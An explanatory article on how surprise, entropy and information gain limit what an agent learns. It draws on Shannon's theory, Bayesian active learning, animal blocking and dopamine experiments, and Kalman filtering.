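# Why predictable worlds teach agents little, and how surprise drives exploration

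## What do entropy, surprise and learning signal mean?

In the study of learning and decision-making, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a foraging bird, a warehouse robot or a program that plays a game. Its environment is everything outside it that produces those observations and responds to its actions. A reward is a number that scores how well the agent is doing, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. Exploration means acting to find something out, rather than to get a reward the agent already expects.

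An agent learns when its observations differ from its expectations. The argument built on this idea makes three claims. First, a predictable world gives an agent weak learning signals, where a learning signal is whatever in an observation changes the agent's model of the world or its behaviour. Second, exploration needs something unpredictable to resolve, because an agent already certain of every outcome has nothing to find out. Third, the agent must be able to perceive the unpredictability, since variation it cannot sense cannot change what it does. How far these claims hold depends on what "unpredictable" means, and the word covers several quantities that often differ. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, has exact measures for them.

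### Surprise and entropy

The surprise, or surprisal, of an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to it, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. For example, suppose a lamp is on with probability p each time the agent looks, regardless of its earlier states. An agent that gives "on" a probability of 0.5 gets 1 bit of surprise whether the lamp is on or off. An agent that gives "on" a probability of 0.99 gets 0.01 bits when the lamp is on and 6.64 bits when it is off. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that surprise is also the smallest number of bits that can record the outcome for a reader who holds the same probabilities.

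Entropy is the average surprise of an agent whose probabilities are the true ones. For the lamp,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy, or average surprise, of a lamp that is on with probability p is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.469 bits at p = 0.9 and 0.081 bits at p = 0.99. A lamp that is always on has an entropy of zero. At p = 0.99, seeing the lamp off is a large surprise, but it happens only once in a hundred observations on average, so it adds just 0.066 bits to the entropy. The other 0.014 bits come from the observations when the lamp is on.

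Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, derived the entropy formula in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) from three conditions that a measure of uncertainty should meet. It should vary continuously with the probabilities. When outcomes are equally likely, it should rise with their number. If a choice is split into two successive choices, the total uncertainty should be the weighted sum of the uncertainties of the parts. Shannon proved that only −K Σ p log p meets all three conditions, where the constant K only sets the unit. He thought the definition's implications justified it better than this proof did.

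### Entropy depends on what the agent already knows

One of Shannon's examples is a machine that computes the successive digits of π. Its output has zero entropy because a rule determines every digit, and anyone who knows the rule could build a second machine instead of transmitting the digits. An observer who knows only that the digits run from 0 to 9 has log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits of uncertainty about each one. The uncertainty therefore depends on what the observer knows about the process.

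Conditional entropy is the average entropy left in one variable once the observer knows another. Extra knowledge never raises entropy on average. Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is how much knowing one variable reduces the entropy of the other on average, measured in bits. It cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, which limits how much a single look at the lamp can teach.

Suppose the lamp is on half the time, and the agent sees only an indicator that matches the lamp 99 times in 100. Shannon worked through the same numbers for a telegraph-like channel that sends 1,000 binary symbols a second and garbles 1% of them. This channel transmits 919 bits a second, which is the 1,000 bits sent minus the conditional entropy of what was sent given what arrived, 0.081 bits per symbol. Subtracting only the 10 garbled symbols would give 990 bits, but the receiver does not know which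 symbols are wrong. The same method would give 500 bits a second for a channel of pure noise, because half its symbols would be right by luck. The 0.081 bits of remaining uncertainty are the same as for the nearly certain lamp, because once the agent has read the indicator, one state of the lamp has a probability of 0.99.

An agent's knowledge may also sit in its memory. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) applies the same subtraction to memory, taking the uncertainty about the next observation and subtracting the uncertainty that remains given the memory. If a lamp strictly alternates between on and off, an agent with no memory finds the two equally likely, so each look has an entropy of 1 bit. For an agent that remembers the previous look, the entropy is zero. A low-entropy world is therefore one whose next observation is nearly certain given what the agent already knows, and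 the same lamp can be a low-entropy world for one agent and a high-entropy world for another.

Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Synchronizing to the Environment*, quantified this. Their agent builds a model from a stream of observations and tries to estimate the entropy rate, the randomness per observation that remains however much of the past it takes into account. They proved that regularities the agent misses look like randomness to it. If it divides the entropy of a block of L observations by L, it overestimates the entropy rate by E/L, where E is the number of bits the past carries about the future. For the alternating lamp, E is 1 bit and the true rate is zero, so the agent estimates 1 bit of randomness per look with blocks of one look and 0.1 bits with blocks of ten. This is one way the claim about perception can matter, because an agent with too short a window mistakes the lamp's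 learnable pattern for noise.

Researchers who build test worlds for artificial agents often sort them by conditional entropy. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) uses two ten-by-ten grids, classed by the entropy of the next state given the agent's action. In the low-entropy grid, the agent looks for the single exit of a maze that never changes. In the high-entropy grid, it catches butterflies that move at random. The agent still controls its own moves, so all the unpredictability comes from the butterflies. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) observe in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that agents built to seek entropy and agents built to reduce it each do well in some environments, depending on how much entropy the environment has to begin with.

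### Average surprise is the world's entropy plus the model's error

So far the agent's probabilities have mostly been the true ones. Usually they are not. Let the lamp be on with probability p while the agent believes the probability is q. Its average surprise, the cross-entropy, is

−p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q).

Add H(p) to this expression and subtract it again, and the sum falls into two parts:

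cross-entropy = H(p) + [p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the agent's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. For a lamp that is on 90% of the time, the figures in bits are these:

| Agent's estimate q | Average surprise | Entropy of the lamp | Error of the model (KL) |
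|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.8 | 0.522 | 0.469 | 0.053 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.677 | 0.469 | 0.208 |

The part of the surprise that comes from the model's error is reducible, because more observations of the lamp can reduce that error to zero. The lamp's entropy is irreducible, since watching the lamp doesn't change it. The last row shows that overconfidence also hurts, as an agent that expects the lamp to be on almost always does worse than one that puts the probability at 0.8.

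The agent in the first row averages 1 bit of surprise, and learning could reduce that by more than half a bit. An agent that gives a probability of 0.5 to a lamp that lights at random half the time also averages exactly 1 bit, but it has nothing left to learn.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained with the same arithmetic. They learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its score for "chocolate" is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. The average of these scores over all the tokens is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity. Raschka uses natural logarithms, so a fair coin scores 0.693 instead of 1, but only the unit differs.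 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes log-perplexity as a common measure for comparing AI developers' models.

Since the loss is an average surprise, it has a floor. In *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), even an omniscient predictor has a loss above zero, and the reducible error is the KL divergence between that predictor's probabilities and the learner's. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) calls the floor the irreducible loss. The floor is a property of the data, not the model, though it depends on how much context the predictor has. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), the loss at each context length falls towards the conditional entropy for that length. A longer context can only lower this limit, as one remembered look does for the alternating lamp.

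In practice, it is hard to separate a model's loss into entropy and error because nobody knows the true probabilities of English. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that the loss on a given word does not show how much comes from each, and that finding out requires asking people how they would continue the sentence. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) uses a statistical method instead. As models grow, their loss seems to follow a power law plus a constant, and subtracting the constant leaves the reducible loss. Treating the constant as entropy assumes that a large enough model with enough data would match the true distribution exactly. If it would not, the constant also includes some error that a better method could remove.

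The split also explains why surprise and learning signal are different. Suppose an agent correctly believes the lamp is on 90% of the time, then finds it off. Its surprise is large, at 3.32 bits, but it should not change its belief. The prediction error, which is the observed value minus the predicted one, shows why. If "on" is 1 and "off" is 0, the error is +0.1 when the lamp is on and −0.9 when it is off, so the errors cancel over nine "on"s and one "off". An agent that starts at q = 0.5 has errors of +0.5 and −0.5, which average +0.4 in the same nine-to-one mix and so raise its estimate. Over many looks the average error is p − q. It is zero once the model is right, while surprise still averages 0.469 bits a look.

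### Randomness in the world, uncertainty about it, and randomness in the agent's choices

The lamp's entropy describes the world, which is different from an agent's uncertainty about the lamp. That uncertainty can be large even when nothing in the world happens by chance. *Challenges for artificial cognitive systems* (2025) argues that a natural environment can be uncertain without being noisy or chaotic, as long as it is complex enough that a creature has trouble anticipating it.

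One prediction can involve both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of two types of lamp, one on 90% of the time and the other on 10% of the time, and an agent does not know which type it has bought. Before its first look, the agent should give "on" a probability of 0.5, so its total uncertainty about the outcome is 1 bit. If it knew the type, 0.469 bits would remain. The other 0.531 bits are the mutual information between the type and the outcome, which is how much the agent learns about the type from its first look, on average. This decomposition is standard in machine learning. The part that remains when the type is known is called aleatoric uncertainty, and the part that comes from the agent's ignorance is called epistemic uncertainty. Most authors treat these terms as synonyms for irreducible and reducible uncertainty.

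Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that epistemic uncertainty is not always reducible. The counterexample can be restated with lamps in two rooms. The lamp in room A is on or off at random with equal probability each time the agent looks. The lamp in room B is permanently on or permanently off, and the agent has no idea which. The agent therefore has 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp in room B, and it spends all its time in room A. The standard measure classes the whole bit as epistemic, because someone who knew the state of room B would have no uncertainty. A million looks in room A would not reduce this uncertainty, but one look in room B would remove it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on how the agent can gather data as well as on the uncertainty itself. He also analyzes the intermediate case, in which the lamp in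 room B is slightly unreliable and the agent looks there on only a small fraction of its turns. The total number of looks it needs then grows in inverse proportion to that fraction.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) presents a similar view, in which uncertainty divides exactly into reducible and irreducible parts only once someone has specified how to score predictions, how the learner turns data into predictions, and which policy collects the data. The policy matters most for exploration, because an agent that never leaves room A cannot reduce its uncertainty about room B, however well it learns.

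Policy entropy is the randomness of the agent's own choices. An agent that tosses a fair coin to decide which of two rooms to enter has a policy entropy of 1 bit, even if it already knows that both lamps are always on. In that case, its behaviour varies but it learns nothing.

*Physical Embodiment Enables Information Processing Beyond Explicit Sensing in Active Matter* (2025) tracks the entropy of an agent's choices as it learns to steer to a target in an inert environment, where nothing disturbs it. At the start, each of its five actions had a probability of 0.2, giving an entropy of 2.32 bits. Training made the agent's choices more deterministic far from the target than close to it, and the agent settled on moving straight inwards. The environment stayed inert throughout, so the change in entropy was entirely in the agent.

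Engineers often raise policy entropy on purpose. *Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control* (2025) compares two controllers for a simulated four-rotor drone. One earns a bonus for keeping its choices random, and the size of the bonus is adjusted during training. The other has a deterministic policy with noise added from outside. Both reached the target from moderate distances, but the deterministic controller crashed when it started from the most extreme point in their training. The paper attributes the difference to the first controller's better exploration. It also reports that the deterministic controller showed catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during later training, so exploration may not explain the whole difference.

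*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) measures the entropy of an exploring agent's choices and observations separately, because the two can vary independently. Agents that sought novelty had the lowest entropy on both measures, meaning that their choices and observations varied less than those of agents with other motives.

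## Why does a predictable world teach an agent so little?

An observation can teach an agent no more than it surprises the agent. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities when evidence arrives. Let θ stand for one possible set of rules for the world, and let x be what the agent observes. The agent gives θ the probability P(θ) before the observation and P(θ | x) after it, and Bayes' rule relates the two:

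P(θ | x) / P(θ) = P(x | θ) / P(x).

The term P(x | θ) is the probability that x would occur if the rules were θ. Like any probability, it is at most 1, so the right-hand side is at most 1/P(x), and its logarithm is at most −log₂ P(x), which is the surprise of x. The information gain from x is the average of the logarithm of the left-hand side, taken over the agent's revised probabilities. It therefore cannot exceed the surprise. Averaging again, over all the observations the agent thinks possible, gives

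expected information gain = H(X) − H(X | θ) ≤ H(X),

where H(X) is the entropy of the agent's own prediction and H(X | θ) is the entropy that would remain if it knew the rules. An agent certain of its next observation has H(X) = 0 and expects to learn nothing from it.

The limit falls as the agent learns. For the agent whose lamp is on either 90% or 10% of the time, depending on its type, the first look gives an average of 0.531 bits about the type. If the lamp is on, the second look gives an average of 0.211 bits, and if it is on again, the third gives 0.030. The average surprise never falls below 0.469 bits, but less and less of it is information about the type.

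These averages use the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. An agent that gives "on" a probability of 0.99 expects to learn at most 0.081 bits from its next look. If the lamp is on only 90% of the time, the agent's surprise averages 0.677 bits, so it may learn more than it expects.

### A deterministic maze can teach a great deal

A newcomer to a maze whose corridors never move learns something at almost every turn, even though the maze contains no randomness. The limit on learning depends on the entropy of the agent's prediction, and a newcomer cannot predict where an unfamiliar corridor leads.

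Little and Sommer (2011), in *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, built simulated worlds in which an agent's learning can be calculated. In one class, each world has 20 states and three actions. In each state, action 1 always leads to the same target state, which the designers pick at random when they create the world. Action 2 leads to one of two targets with equal probability, and action 3 to one of three. The agent knows how the designers pick targets but not which ones they picked. They are more likely to pick state 1 than any other state, with a probability of 0.25 for action 1, so the agent starts with about 4.0 bits of uncertainty about where action 1 leads. Trying it once removes all of that uncertainty, so a second try in the same state teaches nothing.

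The first result of action 2 is slightly less predictable than that of action 1, at about 4.1 bits, but 1 bit of that is a coin toss that would remain even if the agent knew both targets. The first try therefore teaches about 3.1 bits. Action 1 is deterministic, so its first try in each state teaches more and later tries teach nothing, for a total of roughly 80 bits over all 20 states. Little and Sommer track progress with a quantity they call missing information, the KL divergence between the agent's model and the world, summed over every action in every state.

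### Learning rules change little after a correct prediction

Few animals or programs apply Bayes' rule exactly, but simpler learning rules behave in a similar way. The best known in psychology is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* (2026) fits its simplest form to the rewards that monkeys receive:

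V(next) = V + α(R − V).

Here V is the reward the animal predicts, R is the reward it gets, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference R − V is the prediction error. Suppose the reward is always 1, the prediction starts at 0 and α is 0.3. The first trial raises the prediction by 0.3, the second by 0.21 and the sixteenth by 0.0014. By then the reward is as large as ever but barely changes the prediction.

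Programs that learn to predict by reducing their surprise follow a similar rule. Suppose a program computes a score z for "the lamp is on" and converts it into a probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its loss is −ln q when the lamp is on and −ln(1 − q) when it is off. Training moves z against the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with z. Since q changes with z at the rate q(1 − q), the gradient is q − 1 when the lamp is on and q when it is off. In both cases, this is the prediction minus the outcome, counting on as 1 and off as 0. At q = 0.99, the gradient is −0.01 if the lamp is on and 0.99 if it is off. A neural network's training computes the gradient for every parameter from errors like this one, so a confident and correct prediction leaves the network nearly unchanged. For a language model, the gradient on the score of the correct token is the token's probability minus 1, so a token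 predicted with a probability of 0.999 adds almost nothing to training.

An animal that has repeatedly met a cue with no consequence is slower to learn about that cue later, an effect called latent inhibition. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) points out that the Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot explain this. No reward was predicted and none came, so the prediction error was zero, and under the rule the cue should be as easy to learn about as a new one. Other theories let the learning rate depend on experience, and *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) contrasts two of them. In Mackintosh's theory, animals pay more attention to cues that predict reliably. In Pearce and Hall's theory, they pay more attention to cues whose consequences are uncertain, so they should find it harder to link a reliable cue to something new. If Pearce and Hall are right,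 a predictable world reduces both the prediction error and the rate at which the animal learns from it.

### Blocking as a test of surprise

If learning depends on surprise, an animal should learn little about a new cue that accompanies an outcome it already expects. The psychologist Leon Kamin tested this in the late 1960s, as described in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* (Seraganian, 2022). Kamin taught rats to press a bar for food, then paired a noise with a foot shock 16 times. In eight further trials, a light came on together with the noise, followed by the shock. A control group received only these eight trials. Kamin then presented the light alone and measured how far the rats stopped pressing, using a suppression ratio that is 0.5 for a rat that presses as usual and 0 for one that stops completely. The control group scored about 0.05, which indicates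 strong fear of the light. The rats that had already learned about the noise scored 0.45, which indicates almost no fear of it.

Both groups had received the light and shock together equally often, so pairing alone could not explain the difference. Kamin concluded that the earlier training had made the shock unsurprising, which blocked learning about the light. The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives the same result because it predicts the shock by adding up the strengths of all the cues present. With a learning rate of 0.3 for each cue, the noise reaches a strength of 0.997 after 16 trials, leaving an error of only 0.003 for the noise and light to share. After eight more trials, the light's strength is 0.002, compared with 0.50 in the control group. Dudhabhate and Costa add that later experimenters restored learning about the added cue by changing the reward's size or sensory properties, which made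 the outcome surprising again.

Researchers came to expect any theory of learning to explain blocking, and they reported the effect in humans, rabbits, honeybees and molluscs as well as rats. It has proved less dependable than this record suggests. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) describes 15 attempts to produce blocking in mice and rats, some with shocks and others with food. None gave a statistically significant effect. The last attempt exactly repeated a published experiment, using 60 rats and a protocol registered in advance. It had a more than 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but no trace of one appeared. Across all 15 experiments, the data were nearly eight times as likely if blocking did not occur as if it did.

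Seraganian objects that the design of these experiments could have hidden the effect. In ten of them, the old cue and the added one were both sounds, so animals may have responded to the added cue because it resembled the old one. In three others, including the exact repetition, the control animals barely responded to the added cue, so there was little response for blocking to reduce. Seraganian also points out that Kamin used a single test trial, while Maes and colleagues averaged over several. A learned response fades during repeated tests without the shock or the food, which shrinks the difference between the two groups.

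In *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes, Krypotos and colleagues (2018) respond to a critic's point about similar cues, noting that other laboratories have often found blocking with two cues of the same kind. They accept that the effect is real, but say that it is harder to obtain than the literature implies and that nobody knows exactly which conditions it needs. *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* reports blocking in mice, but a visual cue needed prolonged training before it could block, even though the mice already responded to it fully. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* (2025) reports no blocking in people navigating a virtual water maze.

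Successful blocking also has more than one explanation. Under the comparator hypothesis, the animal does learn about the light but responds to it weakly because the noise is the better predictor. In *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning*, Terao and Mizunami (2017) report a related effect in crickets, "auto-blocking", which they argue fits prediction error but not its rivals. Blocking is therefore reasonable but fragile evidence that surprise drives learning in animals. The limit on information gain is a theorem and does not depend on blocking experiments, which test whether animals' learning actually follows prediction error.

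### Dopamine and prediction error

The brain offers a more direct test. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from monkeys' midbrain neurons, which release the chemical dopamine, with an algorithm called temporal-difference learning. The algorithm extends the Rescorla–Wagner rule to events that unfold in time. Its prediction error is

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state),

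where r is the reward received now, V is the reward expected from a state onwards and γ discounts later rewards. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons in those experiments matched this pattern. They fired more after an unexpected reward, did not change their firing after a fully expected one, and fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive.

Dopamine neurons also behave as the theory predicts in blocking experiments. Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, reports that they did not react when no reward followed a blocked cue, since the animal had not learned to expect one, but fired when a reward did follow. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested whether the signal causes learning. They used light to make dopamine neurons fire in rats during a blocking procedure, creating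 an artificial error signal, and the rats learned about the cue that would otherwise have been blocked.

Researchers now dispute what this signal represents. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, gave inexperienced mice drops of sugar solution at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals reward prediction error, its response to the drops should shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, it grew in every mouse. The researchers propose a model called ANCCR, in which a reward prompts the animal to look back for cues that preceded it more often than chance. This was one of eleven tests, and they report that dopamine release fitted ANCCR and not reward prediction error.

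Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, defend the older theory, temporal-difference learning. Their mice learned that water followed an odour 75% of the time. When the researchers also gave water without warning between trials, the mice licked less after the odour and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different odour came before the extra water, licking did not fall and the dopamine response fell less. Temporal-difference learning can explain this if the model represents the time between trials, while ANCCR predicts the wrong result. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) calls that conclusion premature. Both odours preceded water, so the mice may have treated them as similar, which would have preserved what they had learned about the first.

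Other findings suggest that the prediction errors concern more than reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) presented rats with pairs of neutral cues and no reward. Each cue at first produced a burst of dopamine, which declined as the cue became familiar. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving towards a new theory that either greatly improves the reward-only account or abandons it.

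The dispute is about how the brain calculates the signal, in particular whether it works forward from the cue or back from the reward. This disagreement has little bearing on whether predicted outcomes teach less. Jeong and colleagues gave mice sugar drops at random times, so the mice could never predict them exactly, and ANCCR also reproduces blocking in simulations.

### Three situations that produce a weak signal

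An agent may learn little from its observations for any of three reasons, each with a different remedy. It may already know the rules, the things it needs to learn about may never vary, or informative events may be rare.

An agent that has learned the rules of its world needs a new world, or a new part of the old one, to keep learning. Its own behaviour sometimes leads it to one. Smaldino (2018), in *Does Learning Imply a Decrease in the Entropy of Behavior?*, simulated a robot that learned to move around a rectangular arena. Its policy changed seven times in the first 92 moves and then stayed the same for the remaining 410. The entropy of its actions and sensed positions fell at first, then rose when it replaced an about-turn with a left turn, which brought it into a wider variety of positions. The new policy earned less reward, so the extra variety did not help this robot. Smaldino suggests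 that learning in general opens up new options, which bring new uncertainty.

An agent can learn nothing useful from a changing world if the things that matter never vary. A warehouse robot that has only driven on dry floors cannot learn how it brakes on wet ones, even if the goods around it change every hour. In Bayes' rule, every theory about wet floors gives today's observations the same probability, so the ratio P(x | θ)/P(x) is 1 and the information gain is zero, however surprising the observations are. Similarly, if shocks come at the same rate whether or not a tone is sounding, animals do not learn to fear the tone, as Qian and colleagues recall from Rescorla's early work. The tone and the shocks both vary, but the tone carries no information about the shocks. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024) applies the same idea to food,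 comparing its rate during a tone with the average rate over the whole session. Even an observation that carries information has no practical value unless it could change a choice.

Rare events pose a problem of time. Suppose an alarm sounds at random on one step in 1,000. An agent that knows this rate has an entropy of

0.001 × log₂ 1,000 + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.011 bits

per step, about 1% of the entropy of a fair coin. The alarm itself carries almost 10 bits of surprise, so the signal is strong when it comes. An agent that watches for 1,000 steps, however, has a 37% chance of never hearing the alarm at all. It can learn nothing about what the alarm means until it hears one, and a training run that ends too early will miss it.

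Animals seem to compensate for rare rewards by learning more from each one. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. Mice that waited 60 seconds between trials took 94 trials on average to learn the association, and mice that waited 600 seconds took 8.8, so both groups needed about the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, as did learning about shocks. Removing nine out of ten rewards did not slow learning.

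This result contradicts models with a constant learning rate, which predict more learning from more pairings. Rarity alone does not explain it either, because an event ten times as rare carries only 3.3 more bits of surprise, far from a tenfold increase at these intervals. Burke and colleagues explain the result with a model in which learning works backwards from the reward. At least over the intervals they tested, how often informative events occur poorly predicts how fast a mouse learns from them. A program with a fixed learning rate does not learn more from each event when events are rarer.

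### A nearly constant source reveals its own rate quickly

Statistics seems to offer a counterargument to the claim that predictable sources teach little. Fisher information measures how precisely one observation pins down an unknown quantity. For a lamp that is on with probability p, an "on" changes the log of the probability at the rate 1/p as p changes, and an "off" changes it at the rate −1/(1 − p). Averaging the squares of these rates gives

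p × 1/p² + (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)² = 1/(p(1 − p)).

Suppose a lamp is on with probability p each time an agent looks at it. The Fisher information about p from one look is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is smallest at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. The standard error of the estimated rate after n independent looks is √(p(1 − p)/n), so the agent needs far fewer looks to reach the same precision for a nearly constant lamp than for one with p near 0.5.

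| Probability that the lamp is on | Entropy per look (bits) | Fisher information per look | Looks for a standard error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 4 | 2,500 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 11 | 900 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 101 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 0.011 | 1,001 | 10 |

The advantage also appears when learning is measured in bits. Suppose an agent starts out thinking all rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely. From a thousand looks at a lamp that is always on, it gains about 8.5 bits of information about the rate, compared with about 3.9 bits for a fair lamp.

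The limit on information gain still holds, because the agent did not know at the start that the lamp was predictable. Its first look had an entropy of 1 bit. After 1,000 looks with the lamp on every time, it gives "on" a probability of 1,001/1,002, and it can learn at most 0.011 bits from the next look. Further looks refine the estimate but hardly improve the agent's predictions, because the average surprise is already 0.0014 bits a look and even perfect knowledge of the rate could reduce it by no more than that. The agent has only one number to learn about the lamp, and it soon knows that number as precisely as it could need. In Little and Sommer's deterministic worlds, the agent has a separate fact to learn in every state, so it can keep learning for much longer.

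## Which kinds of unpredictability can an agent learn from?

An observation often teaches an agent much less than its surprise would allow, because some surprise comes from chance that no amount of looking removes. Subtracting this irreducible part from the agent's total uncertainty leaves the information gain:

information gain = H(X) − H(X | θ).

Since the agent does not know the rules of the world, θ, it averages H(X | θ) over all the rules it thinks possible, weighting each by its probability. Three lamps show how far apart the two terms can be (all figures in bits):

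| Lamp | Total uncertainty | Irreducible part | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| On at random half the time, and the agent knows this | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always on or always off, and the agent has no idea which | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always on, and the agent knows this | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On its first look at either of the first two lamps, the agent gives "on" a probability of 0.5, so it gets exactly 1 bit of surprise whether the lamp is on or off. You can't tell from that surprise how much the agent learns. After one look at the second lamp, it can predict every later look, but even a thousand looks at the first lamp don't improve its predictions. An agent that seeks surprise for its own sake can get stuck watching the first lamp.

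Most lamps lie between these extremes. Suppose the agent knows only that a lamp is on with some fixed probability, and considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. Its first look again carries 1 bit of surprise. If it already knew the probability, the look would still carry 0.721 bits on average, so it expects to learn 0.279 bits about the probability.

Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, draw the same distinction for gambles. An agent can learn from taking a gamble if it is unsure of the odds, but not if it is already certain that the gamble pays off half the time. The researchers simulated a rat in a T-shaped maze with a small, certain reward in one arm and a larger, uncertain one in the other. The rat did not know the odds in the uncertain arm, and at first it favoured that arm because each visit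 taught it more about them.

### Measuring the gain from predictions alone

The agent could also measure the gain as the fall in its uncertainty about the rules, H(θ) − H(θ | X). This gives the same answer because both differences equal H(θ) + H(X) − H(θ, X), where H(θ, X) is the joint entropy of the rules and the observation. With the second lamp, for example, the agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which type of lamp it has and ends with none.

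The equality is useful because the entropy of a neural network's predictions is much easier to calculate than the uncertainty about its millions of parameters. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) uses it to choose which question a learner should ask next. The best question is the one whose answer the models that fit the data so far disagree about most.

Engineers often approximate this by training several networks on the same task. They take the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction and subtract the average entropy of their separate predictions, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes. If two networks both give "on" a probability of 0.5, the result is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the result is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, the same as for the first look at a lamp from the factory that makes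 two types. Here the networks disagree, so a look would show which is closer to the truth.

The result is an estimate, and the agent's beliefs may make it a poor one. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proves that the expected information gain is the agent's best guess at how much its uncertainty about the next observation would fall with unlimited data. For the lamp with an unknown probability, that guess is 0.279 bits. Unlimited looks would actually remove the full 1 bit of uncertainty if the lamp is always on, and none of it if the lamp is on at random half the time.

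The guess can also be badly wrong if the true rules are not among those the agent considers. *Position* (2026) points out that splitting uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts assumes that the agent's models can represent the real process. An agent convinced that every lamp behaves like a fair coin will expect to learn nothing even from a lamp that strictly alternates between on and off, so it has no reason to look for the pattern.

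An agent can also gain information that is of little use to it. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that learners should not simply seek information about their own parameters, because some parameters have little effect on the predictions they need to make. For example, a robot could gain a bit of information from every lamp in a building it will never enter again, but it would have little use for those bits. The paper therefore recommends that a learner take into account which cases it will have to predict.

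### A lamp whose brightness drifts

The lamps so far follow fixed rules, so an agent eventually learns them and the gain falls to zero. A changing world keeps producing new things to learn. The identity still applies if θ stands for the current state of the world as well as its rules. Schwartenbeck and colleagues illustrate the difference with tea. An agent may not know whether there is milk in its cup, which is part of the state, or what milky tea tastes like, which is one of the rules.

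Suppose a lamp's brightness drifts up or down by a small random amount between readings, and the agent measures it with an imperfect light meter. Volatility, v, is the variance of the drift between readings. Stochasticity, s, is the variance of the meter's error. Both make the next reading harder to predict, but only the drift changes the lamp's brightness.

If both kinds of randomness follow a bell curve and the agent knows v and s, the best way to track the brightness is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The agent holds an estimate m of the brightness and a variance P, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. At each look, it does the following:

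1. It adds v to P, because the lamp may have drifted since the last look. Call the result Σ = P + v.
2. It calculates a learning rate, K = Σ/(Σ + s), which is the share of the total variance that comes from its uncertainty about the lamp and not from the meter.
3. It takes a reading r and moves its estimate to m + K(r − m).
4. It reduces its variance to (1 − K)Σ.

The third step is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a learning rate, K, that the agent computes. Suppose the agent starts out very uncertain, with P = 25, and v and s are both 1. On the first look, Σ is 26, so K is 26/27, or 0.96, and the agent's estimate moves almost all the way to the reading. P falls to 0.96. On the second look, K is 1.96/2.96, or 0.66, and on the third it falls to 0.62 and stays there.

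At this point, each look removes exactly as much uncertainty as the drift adds. Setting P equal to its own next value gives P² + vP − vs = 0, whose positive solution is

P = (√(v² + 4vs) − v)/2,

and the steady learning rate is K = P/s.

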